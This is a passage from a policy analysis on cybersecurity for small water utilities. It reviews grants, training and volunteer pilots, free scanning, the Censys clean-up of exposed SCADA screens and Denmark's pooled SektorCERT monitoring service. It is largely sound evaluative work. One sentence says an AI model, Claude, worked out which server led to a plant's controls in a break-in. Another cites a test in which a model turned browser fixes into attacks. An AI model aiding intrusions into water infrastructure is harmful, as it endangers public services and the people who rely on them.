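GAO found that the department's reviews for the State and Local programme met the law's requirements, and that the seven applicants it sampled met the rules that applied to them. GAO could judge the applicants on little beyond procedure, because all seven had not yet submitted projects or spent the money and so reported no progress for 2023. CISA had also missed its September 2024 deadline for a study of whether to distribute the programme's money according to risk.

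The best argument for the grants is that many local projects would not have happened without them, as one official told GAO. The department also credits the programme with producing the first baseline of state and local security. The baseline draws on a free yearly questionnaire that the grants made compulsory for the states and territories. Respondents assess themselves, and a town's score can fall simply because it has learned more about its weaknesses. But if they keep answering after the grants end, the questionnaire could show whether the gains last. Government Technology reported in the programme's final year that most state and local governments still fell short of recommended goals, though they may still have made real progress from a low start.

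CISA could better measure what the grants achieve by using data it may already hold. Grant recipients must sign up at least once for services such as its free scans for weaknesses visible from the internet. CISA could compare each recipient's exposed devices before and after its project with those of similar towns that received nothing. The state that pushed some first-year proposals into the second year accidentally created part of such a comparison, because for a year some towns had their projects while others with equally acceptable plans waited. If a renewed programme again has more good applications than money, a state could draw lots among them and measure the grants' effect at almost no extra cost.

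## Free training, volunteers and free scanning

With free help, a small town doesn't have to apply for a grant or put up matching funds, requirements that kept many towns out of the federal programmes. Free help still takes staff time, which may be even scarcer than money in a two-person department. Companies, charities, volunteers and federal agencies have all offered free help to water utilities in recent years, and the best measured result came from an effort that required almost nothing of the utilities.

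### A pilot meant for 200 utilities

In 2023 the Cyber Readiness Institute, a non-profit that trains small organisations, began offering water utilities a free course with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Microsoft sponsored the work. The partners hoped to reach up to 200 small and medium-sized utilities in two years, according to the institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* (March 2026).

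Each utility put one employee in charge of security. That person took online lessons on passwords and two-step login, software updates, phishing emails and safe file sharing, and could meet regularly with a free coach. To finish, the utility had to submit an equipment list, security policies and a plan for responding to an attack, and declare that it had trained its staff. The program mostly taught office skills. The intruders of July 2026 did not need to trick anyone with an email, but an accurate equipment list might have revealed a few forgotten modems.

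Of the utilities that heard about the course, 113 sent in interest forms, 72 started and 43 finished, which was 22% of the target. The institute also reports that it telephoned more than 1,100 utilities and got 161 interest forms from those calls. The two counts of forms conflict, because the calls alone could not have produced more forms than all recruitment combined. Whichever count is right, few of the utilities that the institute telephoned started the course.

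Over half of the utilities recruited through state and industry associations finished, compared with a third of the others. Utility staff get many offers of help, and they seem to trust the ones that a familiar association passes on.

The pilot also shifted away from the smallest operators. The institute had planned it for utilities with up to 10,000 customers, but about a third of those it engaged were larger. Completion rates were similar at every size, so perhaps 14 of the 43 utilities that finished were among the country's roughly 40,000 small systems.

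### The coaching figures

The institute's main finding is that coaches helped utilities finish. It reports that 76.7% of coached utilities did so, compared with 23.3% of those that worked alone.

The institute seems to have reported the share of finishers that had a coach as the share of coached utilities that finished. Of the 72 utilities that started, 12 chose to go without a coach, which leaves 60 that had one. If 76.7% of those 60 had finished, that would be 46 utilities, more than the 43 that finished in all, so these figures can't be completion rates. The two percentages also add up to exactly 100, and they match 33 and 10 of the 43 finishers. The completion rates in the table therefore assume that 33 coached and 10 uncoached utilities finished.

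| | Started | Finished | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a coach | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| Without a coach | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| All utilities | 72 | 43 | 60% |

So the utilities without a coach probably finished more often, but that doesn't mean the coaches put people off. Twelve is a small group, and if coaching made no difference, chance would still give the uncoached utilities a lead this large about 6% of the time. The utilities that turned down a free coach were also likely to be the most confident ones. Still, the pilot doesn't support the claim that coaching raises completion, which the institute uses to recommend that governments pay for coaches across the sector.

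Coaching may still be worth paying for, though a coach who offers guidance can't give participants more time. The 57 respondents to the institute's feedback survey most often cited a lack of security staff (26 responses) as a reason they might not act on what they had learned, followed by a lack of money (24) and a lack of guidance on how to do the work (13). Some described themselves as "the only employee". The course is meant to take about six weeks, but most participants needed much longer.

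More than 90% of respondents said they understood the basics better, and a similar share said they were likely to act. The institute treats the respondents as people who completed the course, but there were 57 respondents and 43 utilities that finished, so either some utilities sent several replies or some respondents had not finished. The utilities that dropped out gave no reasons, so the account of what stopped them comes mostly from people who completed the course.

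The pilot had no comparison group, and nobody measured the utilities' security before or after. The institute could have cheaply scanned each utility's internet connections at the start and end. The evidence consists of certificates, opinions and 551 trained employees. In *Beyond the Tap*, the institute's managing director, Pailet Koff, nonetheless writes that it and Microsoft have "proven" they can improve cybersecurity "in months, not years", although the pilot took more than two years to get 43 utilities through an introductory course.

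New York's decision to count the course towards licence renewal may last longer. A single wastewater operator sent the state a certificate and asked for credit. The state agreed to four hours and now lists the course with its other approved classes, so it takes operators no extra time.

### Hackers who volunteer

DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, started a volunteer scheme for water utilities in 2024 with the University of Chicago and the National Rural Water Association. Its founders called it DEF CON Franklin, after Benjamin Franklin, who set up a volunteer fire department in Philadelphia. Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, pays for much of it.

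Franklin has attracted many more volunteers than it has placed with utilities. Its co-founder Jake Braun, a former White House cybersecurity official, got 350 names before he had to shut down the sign-up page, according to The Record's *DEF CON volunteers step up to help water sector*. By August 2026 the list had grown to nearly 450, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that month that Franklin had sent 27 of them to work with utilities. They had helped 21 utilities in seven states, and six of those utilities were still in the programme.

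Too few utilities were willing to accept the volunteers' help. Braun told the Vermont newspaper Seven Days that he had "stupidly" expected 49,000 of the country's 50,000 water utilities to sign up. Operators were wary of letting strangers use their computers, and many asked why a foreign government would care about them. The rural water association vouched for the volunteers and found the first utilities. Some still dropped out because they had to replace lead pipes or remove PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, from the water.

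Franklin does not appear to have published how many hours its volunteers gave, or any measure of the utilities' security before and after. The evidence is a few anecdotes. In Wilder, Idaho, a town of 1,500, the public works superintendent, Chelsie Johnson, met a few times with a volunteer and made the improvements he listed. She then showed her counterparts in neighbouring towns how to set up a second login check. Such sharing is hard to measure but could be worth as much as the volunteer's original help.

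Two people run the water and sewage plants in Cavendish, Vermont. One of them, Chris Hughes, had assumed that a plant with a dial-up phone line was safe. A volunteer who used to work for the FBI helped him understand how attackers think. Hughes covered the Wi-Fi password written on the plant's router, started monitoring his network, and learned to keep a full copy of his control computer on a separate drive. A backup like that got Braham's plant running again in July.

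Hughes also had help from Forest Anderson, a former water operator who works as a paid adviser for the Vermont Rural Water Association under a separate government-funded pilot. Anderson visited dozens of water and sewage plants in about a year, more than all of Franklin's volunteers had reached in nearly two years, though some of his visits may have been brief.

If each of the roughly 45,500 community water systems nationwide serving fewer than 10,000 people needs 40 hours of expert help, the total is 1.8 million hours. That is about 4,000 hours for each of the 450 volunteers, or two years of full-time work. About 180 paid advisers, each helping 50 systems a year, could cover all the systems in five years. At $150,000 each, including travel, they would cost about $27 million a year, less than a tenth of what Senator Schiff's bill would authorise for drinking water alone.

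The rural water associations employ "circuit riders", technical advisers funded by the Department of Agriculture who travel between small systems. A House bill introduced in March 2025 would add cybersecurity to their work, and the Cyber Readiness Institute recommends something similar. The figure of 180 advisers is an illustration, and nobody has tested whether a week of advice makes a plant harder to attack. But a former operator from the local association starts with the trust that Franklin took months to earn.

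### Free like a puppy

Security companies have offered water utilities many free products. Franklin studied the offers and concluded that small utilities could not use most of them. Some companies gave away licences for a device that the utility first had to buy. Others gave away monitoring, but the utility needed an expensive consultant to read the results. Braun called these services "free like a puppy". Utilities had been under pressure to explain why they turned the offers down, and the study gave them a credible reason.

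It also explains why Franklin changed direction. Braun told The Record, in *Cyber volunteer effort for small water utilities announces new MSSP effort*, that the volunteer model had worked but was difficult to expand. On 7 August 2026, less than two weeks after the Minnesota attacks, Franklin and the rural water association launched the Water Watch Center, through which Franklin pays five security companies to monitor the networks of utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people. When a company spots a problem, it alerts the utility, which can fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer. The association collects what the companies learn and plans to share it, without names, with WaterISAC.

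Volunteers connect each utility to the service, which turned out to be one of the most expensive steps. This uses their time better than general advice does, because it is a defined job that needs their skill once, and a company then does the daily monitoring. The companies also work in different ways, so Franklin can compare them.

Matt Hartman of the security company Merlin Group told SiliconANGLE that such monitoring helps only if it covers the control equipment, because a service built for office computers may not notice someone connecting directly to a controller. The July intruders probably got in that way, through modems that would not have appeared on any office network. Someone must also be available to act on the alerts. Braun told Cybersecurity Dive about a utility that had nobody to do so, with only two employees, one of whom also had to run the town's Fourth of July parade.

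Funding is also uncertain. Newmark provided the first money, and in August Braun was waiting to hear about two other large grants. He had enough to keep going. But he wants to add tens of thousands of utilities, and says the federal government will eventually have to pay. Congress already funds the association's work with rural systems, so he thinks it could "just change the number". Denmark's utilities pay for a similar service themselves.

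### What CISA's free scans can show

CISA offers free scanning to any operator of critical infrastructure. The operator gives CISA its public internet addresses, and CISA checks them regularly for known weaknesses and sends a report. Enrolment nearly doubled in two years, to 7,791 organisations at the end of August 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Over the same period, the average time enrolled organisations took to fix weaknesses fell from 60 days to 30.

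That is one of the few before-and-after figures for any free programme. Organisations that sign up for a free scan probably care more about security than those that don't, so they might have become faster anyway. The group also changed as it grew, but that can't easily explain the whole fall, so some members must have sped up. If the original members had still taken 60 days, and newcomers made up half the group, the newcomers would have had to fix everything instantly to bring the average down to 30. This calculation counts every organisation equally, and a few large ones with many weaknesses could distort the average.

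The scans may not have caused it. CISA was also adding to a public list of weaknesses that attackers were known to be using, which everyone, enrolled or not, could use to decide what to fix first. To separate the two effects, CISA would need to compare enrolled organisations with similar ones that had not signed up, which it could do from outside their networks.

Even if the scans caused all of the improvement, few small operators get them. The 7,791 organisations come from every sector, including hospitals, schools and factories. If all of them were community water systems, they would make up only 16% of the country's total.

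The scans can also miss the cellular modems that CISA warned of in July, because a utility can only register the addresses it knows about and the modems may be missing from its records. A town could get a clean report every week even though an outsider could switch off one of its pumps.

EPA also searches the internet for exposed water equipment and then finds the owner, so utilities do not have to apply or enrol, or even know that they have a problem. In June 2025 it found four Colorado water systems whose control systems anyone could reach, and told the state. State staff who already visited those utilities contacted them straight away, according to Aqua Talk's *Coordination with Public Water Systems on SCADA Vulnerabilities* (2025). Nationally, EPA (2026) reported that it had found weaknesses at 277 water systems in 2025 and eliminated 350 vulnerabilities, but it did not say how many weaknesses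 it found and failed to fix. The 277 systems are more than six times the number that finished the training pilot, and EPA found them in half the time or less.

### The water screens that Censys found

The best-documented case of this approach began in October 2024, when researchers at Censys, an internet-scanning company, noticed a security certificate containing the word "SCADA". The term refers to systems that supervise and control industrial equipment. Web servers with this certificate were running the same product, a control screen that water plant staff open in a browser.

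Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* describes 399 of these screens. Only 95 required a login, while 264 let anyone watch the plant without controlling it and 40 let anyone with a browser change its settings. The view-only screens were dangerous too. In the Monterrey break-in, Claude had to work out which server led to the plant's controls, and a public screen with every pump and tank labelled would save an attacker much of that work.

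Censys contacted the software's maker rather than the utilities, because in its experience utilities rarely respond well to a stranger reporting a problem. The maker sent what the researchers called a polite but tepid reply. On 8 October Censys gave EPA the list. EPA prioritized the 304 screens that had no login and had its regional offices follow up. It also contacted the maker, which then began helping its customers.

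Within nine days EPA had confirmed fixes for 24% of the systems, and by mid-November 58% of the unprotected ones were off the public internet or behind a login. In May 2025 Censys did its own count and found fewer than 20 still unprotected, a fall of about 94% in seven months. Many of the screens changed internet address from time to time, so one that had moved could be mistaken for one taken offline. To avoid this, Censys searched for the certificate and matched the names on the pages.

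The product lost 94% of its exposed screens in seven months, which would be unlikely if nobody had been fixing it. There was no comparison group here either, and a few of the screens might have disappeared anyway. Still, this is the strongest evidence so far that outside help closed a gap in small operators' defences, and the work seems to have needed no new law or grant. Censys gave its researchers' time, taxpayers paid for EPA's staff, and the maker supplied the technical support. None of the three organisations published its costs.

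For several reasons, the fix only required operators to take a call and get used to logging in. Every screen ran the same software, so its maker could work out one remedy and repeat it. The page titles included the owner's name and location, so EPA knew whom to call. The maker's staff already knew the product, so nobody at the plant had to diagnose anything. The request came from the government and a supplier the utility already dealt with, roughly the role Franklin needed the rural water association to play. The maker also set up second login checks for its customers.

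One company could see all the customers at once, which helped. In the weakest-link cases Varian described, someone with more to gain has to pay for the least protected. Here the supplier had a reputation to protect and could improve hundreds of plants with some support calls. Judging by its first reply, it probably would not have hurried without EPA.

### Why so many controllers were still exposed in July 2026

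The clean-up dealt with one product, while the July intruders went after controllers, which are much harder to trace to their owners. A controller reachable from the internet usually shows its make and model and little else. Censys says some 50,000 internet hosts use one common industrial protocol, and any of them might be running a water plant or a hobby project. Its researchers once found a brewery's valves, pumps and temperature readings that looked like a water plant's.

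The security company Forescout scanned for exposed Rockwell controllers on 3 August and found 2,844 in the United States, according to The Hacker News' *Over 4,400 Rockwell PLCs Exposed Online, 22 Found in Water Attack Cities* (2026). It placed 22 of them in cities that had been attacked, including 19 on the same mobile carrier's network. Forescout could not confirm that intruders had got into any of them, but the pattern fits the account of modems that contractors had installed on remote pumps.

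The address of each of those controllers identifies only the carrier. EPA can't tell from the outside which town owns the device, and Rockwell may not know either, since it may have sold the device through a distributor years ago. The carrier knows who pays the bill, and a contractor who set up the same modem for a dozen towns might also know the owners. In the 2024 clean-up, the supplier was the one company that could reach every owner. For July's controllers that company may be the carrier, though no published account describes anyone asking a carrier to contact owners.

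Taking a controller off the open internet also takes more work than putting a login on a web page, which is a change of settings. Staff need another safe way to reach the controller, or they have to work on site, as Braham's staff now do.

Published counts of exposed Rockwell controllers in the United States ranged from 1,512 to about 4,148 in early August, according to WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026), which reported an analysis by the security company Flare. The counts differed because they used different methods, not because exposure had changed. Anyone who wants to show progress will have to use one method consistently, as Censys did with its certificate.

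In October, Geller (2026) reported in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* on a new study, which found that neither published warnings nor hacking campaigns had much reduced the amount of equipment left online. General warnings were also free, and the towns attacked in July had been getting them since at least April. In the screens case, by contrast, somebody knew which plant had the problem and got in touch.

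### When the federal money stopped

For years CISA also paid for the free monitoring and warnings that the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) gave state and local bodies. CISA's funding agreement with the non-profit that runs the centre ended on 30 September 2025, and the centre moved to paid membership. CISA said it would instead support states and towns through its own free services.

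A CISA scan provides a report, but the centre also had staff whom a town could call on, and this difference matters most to a small operator. The Cyber Readiness Institute singled out the loss of this hands-on help and expects it to worsen the staffing problems in its survey. There is still a reasonable case against paying for both services, since CISA already scans and issues warnings and similar work by another body can look like duplication.

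Charging for warnings also runs into the free-rider problem. Once analysts have spotted an attack, telling one more town costs almost nothing, so a fee keeps out towns that the centre could serve nearly for free. When a town leaves, the centre loses its reports, and the remaining members learn a little less. WaterISAC charges dues, and very few water plants belong to it. Price may not be the only reason, since WaterISAC covers one sector and publishes some notices for anyone to read. There seems to be no public count of how many towns or utilities left MS-ISAC after the change.

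CISA's own services may shrink next. The Department of Homeland Security's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut money for infrastructure assessments and related security work to about 58% of the 2026 level, Hinchman told Congress. The request would also cut funding by about 65% for the part of CISA that works with other agencies and gives technical help to infrastructure owners. Congress had not settled the year's budget by early December. Hinchman warned that the cuts could limit the help utilities get with assessments and planning, and EPA's strategy for the sector depends on that partnership.

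Automated scans cost little to keep running, so they would probably survive such a cut better than the kind of staff help Littleton received. Braun said he tried to expand Franklin quickly in 2025 partly because EPA and CISA were shrinking. A year later, he was asking Congress to fund it.

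## Denmark's jointly owned monitoring service

Danish utilities pay for their own monitoring service, so it doesn't depend on a donor or a yearly budget vote in parliament. In August 2020 the energy industry set up EnergiCERT, now called SektorCERT, a non-profit computer emergency response team (CERT) that watches for attacks on member companies and helps them respond. *SektorCERT (DK)*, its entry in Trusted Introducer's register of such teams, lists electricity, district heating, water, wastewater and transport companies among those the team serves.

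The district heating association, the electricity association and Energinet, which runs the national grid, founded SektorCERT. They split the costs and board seats equally, according to DANVA (2022), a paper in which the Danish water and wastewater association asked its members to join. The Record's *Nearly two dozen Danish energy companies hacked through firewall bug in May* calls SektorCERT state-funded, perhaps because the state owns Energinet. The water industry's share, at least, comes from the utilities.

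SektorCERT's sensors watch internet traffic at its members, and its analysts alert a company when they suspect an attack. Members also get threat reports at least every quarter, a platform for sharing details of malicious software, and a team that can help during an attack. In 2024 SektorCERT hired the Scandinavian security company mnemonic to back up that team and guarantee help to every member, large or small. Mnemonic has about 375 specialists, who should easily handle a few victims at once. If 22 members each needed 15 people, the number of soldiers Minnesota sent to Winona County, only about 45 specialists would be left for mnemonic's other customers.

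Published membership figures vary. DANVA's paper reported in 2022 that the service helped more than 400 energy companies, SektorCERT counted 300 members in 2023, and mnemonic gave 400 in 2024. These differences probably come from how each source counted. SektorCERT's chairman, Christensen, later gave a figure of more than 300 in *Elnet-infrastruktur og SektorCERT*. Help Net Security's *Danish energy sector hit by a wave of coordinated cyberattacks* reported 270 sensors in 2023, so not every member had one unless some sensors covered several companies.

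### What a small member pays

DANVA covers its share by adding a surcharge to its members' dues. The formula in DANVA's *Sidedokument* (2023) covers four functions: producing drinking water, distributing it, carrying wastewater and treating it. For each function it performs, a utility pays a number of "portions" based on the volume it handles, with one portion covering up to 320,000 cubic metres a year. At 100 litres per person per day, that volume would supply about 8,800 people, so nearly every system classed as small under American law would pay the minimum.

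The table shows the surcharge for a small utility that both produces and distributes drinking water and therefore pays two portions. The dollar figures use an assumed rate of 6.5 kroner (DKK) to the dollar.

| Year | DANVA's total surcharge | Per portion | Small drinking water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (estimate before joining) | DKK 4 million | DKK 1,310 | DKK 2,620 ($400) |
| 2025 (before indexing) | DKK 4.9 million | DKK 1,622 | DKK 3,244 ($500) |
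| 2026 (budget) | DKK 6.8 million | DKK 2,259 | DKK 4,518 ($700) |
| 2027 | DKK 7.1–7.3 million | DKK 2,330–2,382 | about DKK 4,700 ($720) |

The last two rows include DKK 500,000 for DANVA's own security work. The 2026 surcharge comes to about $1.16 per person for a village of 600 and 21 cents for a town of 3,300. That is cheap, but it covers only monitoring, warnings and emergency help. The utility still has to pay for its firewall, its backups and someone to install updates.

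A utility also has to belong to DANVA. With the ordinary dues and two smaller surcharges, a small drinking water utility would pay about DKK 18,700 ($2,900) in 2026, before indexing. A village that wanted only the monitoring might find that too expensive.

Large utilities pay more in total, though not in proportion to their size. For each function, a utility handling 8.49 million cubic metres pays 20 portions, or about DKK 5 per thousand cubic metres. The rate is DKK 7 for a utility at the top of the lowest step, about DKK 14 for one just above that step, and roughly DKK 8 to 11 for most middle-sized ones. A utility handling only 30,000 cubic metres pays DKK 75 per thousand, so the formula does not entirely remove the disadvantage of being very small.

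SektorCERT's total budget is harder to find. The three founders paid DKK 4 million each in 2022, or $1.8 million together. About DKK 6.3 million of DANVA's 2026 surcharge was for SektorCERT. If all four partners paid that much, the total would be about DKK 25 million, or $3.9 million. That would average nearly $10,000 for each of the 400 members, so larger companies would be funding most of the service that a small waterworks gets for $700.

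### Why pooling works

Watching a network around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five people on Denmark's 37-hour week once holidays are included. At an illustrative $100,000 each, a town that did this alone would spend $500,000 a year to keep one analyst on duty. Four hundred members could share the same five people for $1,250 each a year. In its 2022 paper, DANVA similarly argued that there are few good specialists to recruit and that they prefer to work with others in the field.

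SektorCERT used to monitor for eight hours a day, five days a week. According to DANVA's dues proposal, *Fastsættelse af kontingent for 2025 via portions- og kontingentpriser* (2024), monitoring would become continuous and the fee would rise by 10% in each of two years. By the following spring, the second increase had become 20%, according to DANVA's *Fastsættelse af kontingent for 2026* (2025). Members were still to get more than four times the hours for about a third more money, before indexing.

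How DANVA collects the money matters as much as the price. Towns can benefit from warnings that others pay for, so many would decline to pay if each could decide separately. In the United States, where each utility chooses whether to join WaterISAC, very few belong. DANVA's members decide on the surcharge together at a yearly meeting, and it then applies to every portion of every member's dues. A utility can avoid it only by leaving the association, which takes effect on 1 January and requires three months' notice. According to the minutes (DANVA, 2026), nobody asked to speak or to vote on the 2027 surcharge when it came up in May 2026.

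Customers ultimately pay, as they do for most utility security. Danish regulators cap the revenue that water companies can collect, and DANVA (2024) expected payments to SektorCERT to qualify for an increase in the cap. Without the increase, a utility would have to cut other spending to cover the payments, and the association already complains that the cap's efficiency requirements are pushing some members towards bankruptcy.

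Pooling also lets analysts compare data from many companies. The person running a heating plant would learn nothing from a single odd packet, but an analyst who sees the same packet at four plants, or recognises the address it went to, has a reason to call.

### The attacks of May 2023

On 25 April 2023 Zyxel, a Taiwanese manufacturer, disclosed a flaw in firewalls that many SektorCERT members used. An attacker could take full control of the device by sending one specially made data packet, without a username or password. Industrial Cyber's *SektorCERT reports cyber attack against Danish critical infrastructure*, which quotes SektorCERT's report at length, says these firewalls were often the only protection between an attacker and the control systems. Zyxel had an update ready, and on 1 May SektorCERT sent its members an extraordinary warning to install it.

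On 11 May attackers sent the packet to 16 energy companies at once and gained control of 11 firewalls. The other five attempts failed, possibly because the packets were badly formed. The captured firewalls sent the attackers their settings and lists of usernames, which SektorCERT took to be preparation for a further attack. SektorCERT had no staff scheduled outside working hours, but its team worked through the evening and night with members and their suppliers and secured all 11 companies.

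More attacks began on 22 May. The intruders may have used two flaws that Zyxel did not announce until 24 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacking Group Sandworm Linked to Unprecedented Attack on Danish Critical Infrastructure*. They added one company's firewall to Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, and used it to flood targets in the United States and Hong Kong with traffic. In another incident, staff could no longer monitor three remote sites and had to run them by hand. Attempts rose sharply after someone published working attack code on 30 May. In all, attackers got into 22 companies.

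Several of the companies went into "island mode" to contain the attack. The Record took this to mean that they disconnected from the electricity grid. Infosecurity Magazine says they disconnected from the internet, and a summary by IPA, a Japanese government agency, describes cut communication lines and no effect on the power supply. Disconnecting from the internet makes more sense as a response to an attack on firewalls. Plymouth did the same in 2026, and the step took up staff time in both cases.

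### Targeted or not

SektorCERT thought the first attackers knew their targets in advance, because they hit only vulnerable companies even though no public search service listed those companies at the time. The attackers also struck everywhere at once. SektorCERT pointed out that simultaneous attacks defeat information sharing, because no victim has time to warn the next. The shared service still helped on 11 May because one team could see all the victims and call them.

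Later in the month, SektorCERT's analysts noticed a single packet of 1,340 bytes going to an address that Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group, had used about a year earlier. Finding it among billions of others was probably beyond any single heating company. The packet's significance is unclear, and SektorCERT wrote that there was no evidence to accuse Russia.

The security company Forescout later concluded that the second wave was part of a mass campaign against unpatched firewalls, and that no state-sponsored group had singled out Danish companies, according to The Record's *Further analysis of Denmark attacks leads to warning about unpatched network gear*. The hijacking of a firewall to flood foreign websites fits that view, since someone planning to cut off Danish electricity would be unlikely to draw attention to the break-in. Forescout's finding does not contradict SektorCERT's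 account of 11 May.

For a small operator, a mass campaign is arguably the more worrying explanation, because it reaches everyone with the same unpatched device. Most small towns can reasonably assume they aren't on a Russian target list, and a Danish heating company that is on one can do little about it. In 2023 members had 16 days between Zyxel's announcement and the first attack. Epoch AI's test, in which a model turned Firefox's fixes into attacks, suggests that owners of other products may not get that long.

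### Why members had not updated

SektorCERT found that most of the attacks were possible only because companies had not updated their firewalls. According to BankInfoSecurity's *Denmark Hit With Largest Cyberattack on Record* (2023), SektorCERT said several companies had declined the update because there was a charge for installing it. Some assumed that a fairly new firewall already had the latest software, and others thought the vendor was responsible for updating it.

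Installation fees and confusion over responsibility therefore both played a part, but no published count shows how many companies gave each reason. The fee is easier to fix. Suppose a supplier charged $500 to update each firewall (an invented figure). Updating one firewall for each of the 300 members would cost $150,000, about 4% of the estimated $3.9 million budget. The pool could have paid that once and spared its staff a night's work, but it would then have had to make sure that members did not start leaving every other update to it.

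Money would not have helped the companies that believed someone else was installing their updates. Littleton paid a contractor to maintain its firewall, and the update still went uninstalled for months. It costs nothing to state in the supplier's contract who installs updates and within how many days. SektorCERT could also check from outside whether members have acted on a warning and phone those that haven't, as EPA did with the water screens that Censys found.

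The warning of 1 May may have worked better than the 11 compromises suggest, because companies that updated in time were out of the attackers' reach and so are not among the 11. Nobody has published how many members had the vulnerable firewalls in April, or how many had fixed them by 11 May. Those two numbers would show how much a warning from a trusted body helps.

### Did detection prevent something worse?

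SektorCERT wrote that without its sensors, its analysts and its members' cooperation, the attack "could have had operational consequences" for Danish infrastructure. Elsewhere in the report, it said that only its quick reaction with members and suppliers saved the infrastructure.

The first claim is plausible. In Denmark, attackers controlled 11 firewalls that guarded industrial equipment, and a defender shut them out of all 11 within a day. At Littleton, intruders stayed for ten months, and sensors were running for part of that time. The companies and attackers differ too much for a fair comparison, but the gap in time is large, and one likely reason is that Denmark already had analysts reading its sensors' data.

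Nobody has made the comparison needed to support the second claim. The intruders of 11 May collected settings and usernames, and nobody knows whether they meant to do anything else. The Littleton intruders also collected information and never cut the power. The Mirai operators wanted the firewalls' internet connections and had no obvious interest in heating or electricity. Members also protected themselves by disconnecting. The only detailed account is by SektorCERT, which has an interest in showing its members that their fees are worth paying.

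If Forescout is right about the second wave, the same campaign hit companies in other countries that used the same firewalls but had no shared monitoring. How long the intruders stayed in those networks, and what they did there, would show roughly how much difference the Danish service made. Similar Danish companies that were not members in 2023 would be a better comparison, if there were enough of them.

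SektorCERT's speed on 11 May also depended on people choosing to stay late. If an attack had started on a Friday evening, the service would have been unstaffed for more than 60 hours. The intruders in Minnesota did their damage overnight between a Sunday and a Monday. Continuous monitoring is the remedy for attacks at such hours, but it would still miss a modem that a contractor had fitted to a remote pump if the traffic never passed one of SektorCERT's sensors.

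### The waterworks at Tureby Alkestrup

The Tureby Alkestrup waterworks supplies several villages about 35 kilometres south of Copenhagen. In late December 2024 hackers got into its control system and changed the water pressure, which burst a pipe. About 50 homes had no water for seven hours and about 450 had none for an hour, according to UNN's *Denmark accuses Russia of cyberattacks on water utility leaving homes without water*. The waterworks noticed quickly and restored the supply. CFCS, Denmark's national cyber security centre, attributed the intrusion to a pro-Russian activist group and said the control equipment had weak security.

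A year later the Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Russia is responsible for destructive and disruptive cyber-attacks against Denmark* (2025) named the group as Z-Pentest and said it had links to the Russian state. That is a firmer attribution than the American government has offered for July 2026. The Danish target had no military value, and the service thinks such attacks are meant to create insecurity and punish Denmark for supporting Ukraine.

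The outage cost residents only about $11,500, not counting repairs, assuming 2.5 people per home and FEMA's value for a day without water. A utility that size would pay about that much in SektorCERT surcharges over 16 years. The surcharge would be only a fair bargain as insurance against one afternoon without water, but it looks better if monitoring also protects against a longer outage, or if an attack on one village lets SektorCERT warn the next.

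Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the waterworks' head, Jan Hansen, advised other utilities to buy insurance and not to cut costs on cybersecurity. His advice implies that Tureby Alkestrup had saved money on its own security before the attack. If so, it made the decision that the Gordon–Loeb example predicts for a utility counting only its own losses. Households bore most of the inconvenience, but they may also have been the ones who saved the money, because customers own many small Danish waterworks.

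It is not publicly known whether the Tureby Alkestrup waterworks belonged to SektorCERT. The water industry takes part in SektorCERT through DANVA, while some 1,600 small customer-owned waterworks have their own association, according to DK Havenergi's *Network of sensors to prevent cyberattacks on water utilities* (2025). That association, Danske Vandværker, has used Tureby Alkestrup as a case study in its emergency training. A village waterworks of that type could easily have been outside the shared service, but that is a guess. Until it is known whether the waterworks was a member, the case can't count as a failure of SektorCERT or as evidence of what happens without it.

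Whether or not that doubt is justified, the model has a weakness, because billing through an association reaches every member, however small, but nobody outside it. If the smallest waterworks join a different association that does not buy the service, the operators with the least security are left out. The cheapest remedy would be for that association to buy in too. If its 1,600 members each paid DANVA's minimum of two portions, they would raise about DKK 7.2 million a year, slightly more than DANVA's whole surcharge for 2026. But visiting 1,600 sites to install sensors would cost much more than visiting 300 did.

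### What European law asks of small utilities

NIS2 is a European Union directive that sets security duties for organisations in important sectors. It generally leaves out those with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover, though governments may add smaller ones that are important enough. Denmark's law implementing it came into force in the summer of 2025. In May 2026, DANVA's chairwoman told members that the new rules tighten requirements for the water companies they cover. Vejle Brandvæsen, Vejle's fire service, explains in a briefing for waterworks that these are the larger utilities.

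So a village waterworks like Tureby Alkestrup's is probably exempt, as a similar American one is under the 2018 water law. Vejle's fire service still recommends that everyone have at least two-factor login, secure passwords, an updated firewall and an emergency plan for computer failures, but nobody checks whether they do.

Miljøstyrelsen's *Vejledning til vandsektoren om foranstaltninger* (2026), guidance from the Danish environmental protection agency, says that the measures required of covered utilities should extend to the systems that run pumps and treatment, because the service depends on them. This settled a question that American rules have left unclear. The guidance appeared in April 2026, about nine months after the law took effect, so companies had to begin complying before they had the agency's advice on what compliance involved.

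District heating has a much lower threshold. Dansk Fjernvarme's 2024 presentation *Beredskabslovgivning for fjernvarme og fjernkøling* said the coming preparedness law would apply to companies delivering more than 50 terajoules of heat a year, enough for about 770 houses using 18 megawatt-hours each. TSA's proposed rule for American gas utilities starts at 275,000 meters. Danish lawmakers could set the threshold so low partly because a shared service already existed, and the presentation said that heating companies "luckily" owned one. The later rules for the whole energy sector, *Bekendtgørelse om modstandsdygtighed og beredskab i energisektoren*, sort companies into levels and include a chapter on IT security services, so the law now assumes that such services are available.

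DANVA's 2022 paper recommended that water companies join the service, partly because NIS2 was coming and a typical company would not have the skills to comply alone. The expected mandate gave utilities a reason to pay for the service, which in turn made the mandate easier to meet. In the United States, by contrast, the EPA memorandum was challenged in court while the free help that might have made it workable was still small.

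### Has anyone copied it?

There is no clear case of another country copying SektorCERT, which Christensen says took its own inspiration from the finance industry. Norway has two similar bodies. *Together for a safer power sector* (2025), by the member company Cegal, describes KraftCERT, which serves the power industry. *Erfaringer med cybersikkerhet i VA-sektoren* (Tveiten, 2023) describes Kommune-CSIRT, a non-profit that advises municipalities one to one on everything they run, including water. A town's water department can use the same service as its schools and offices, which suits places where one person looks after all the computers.

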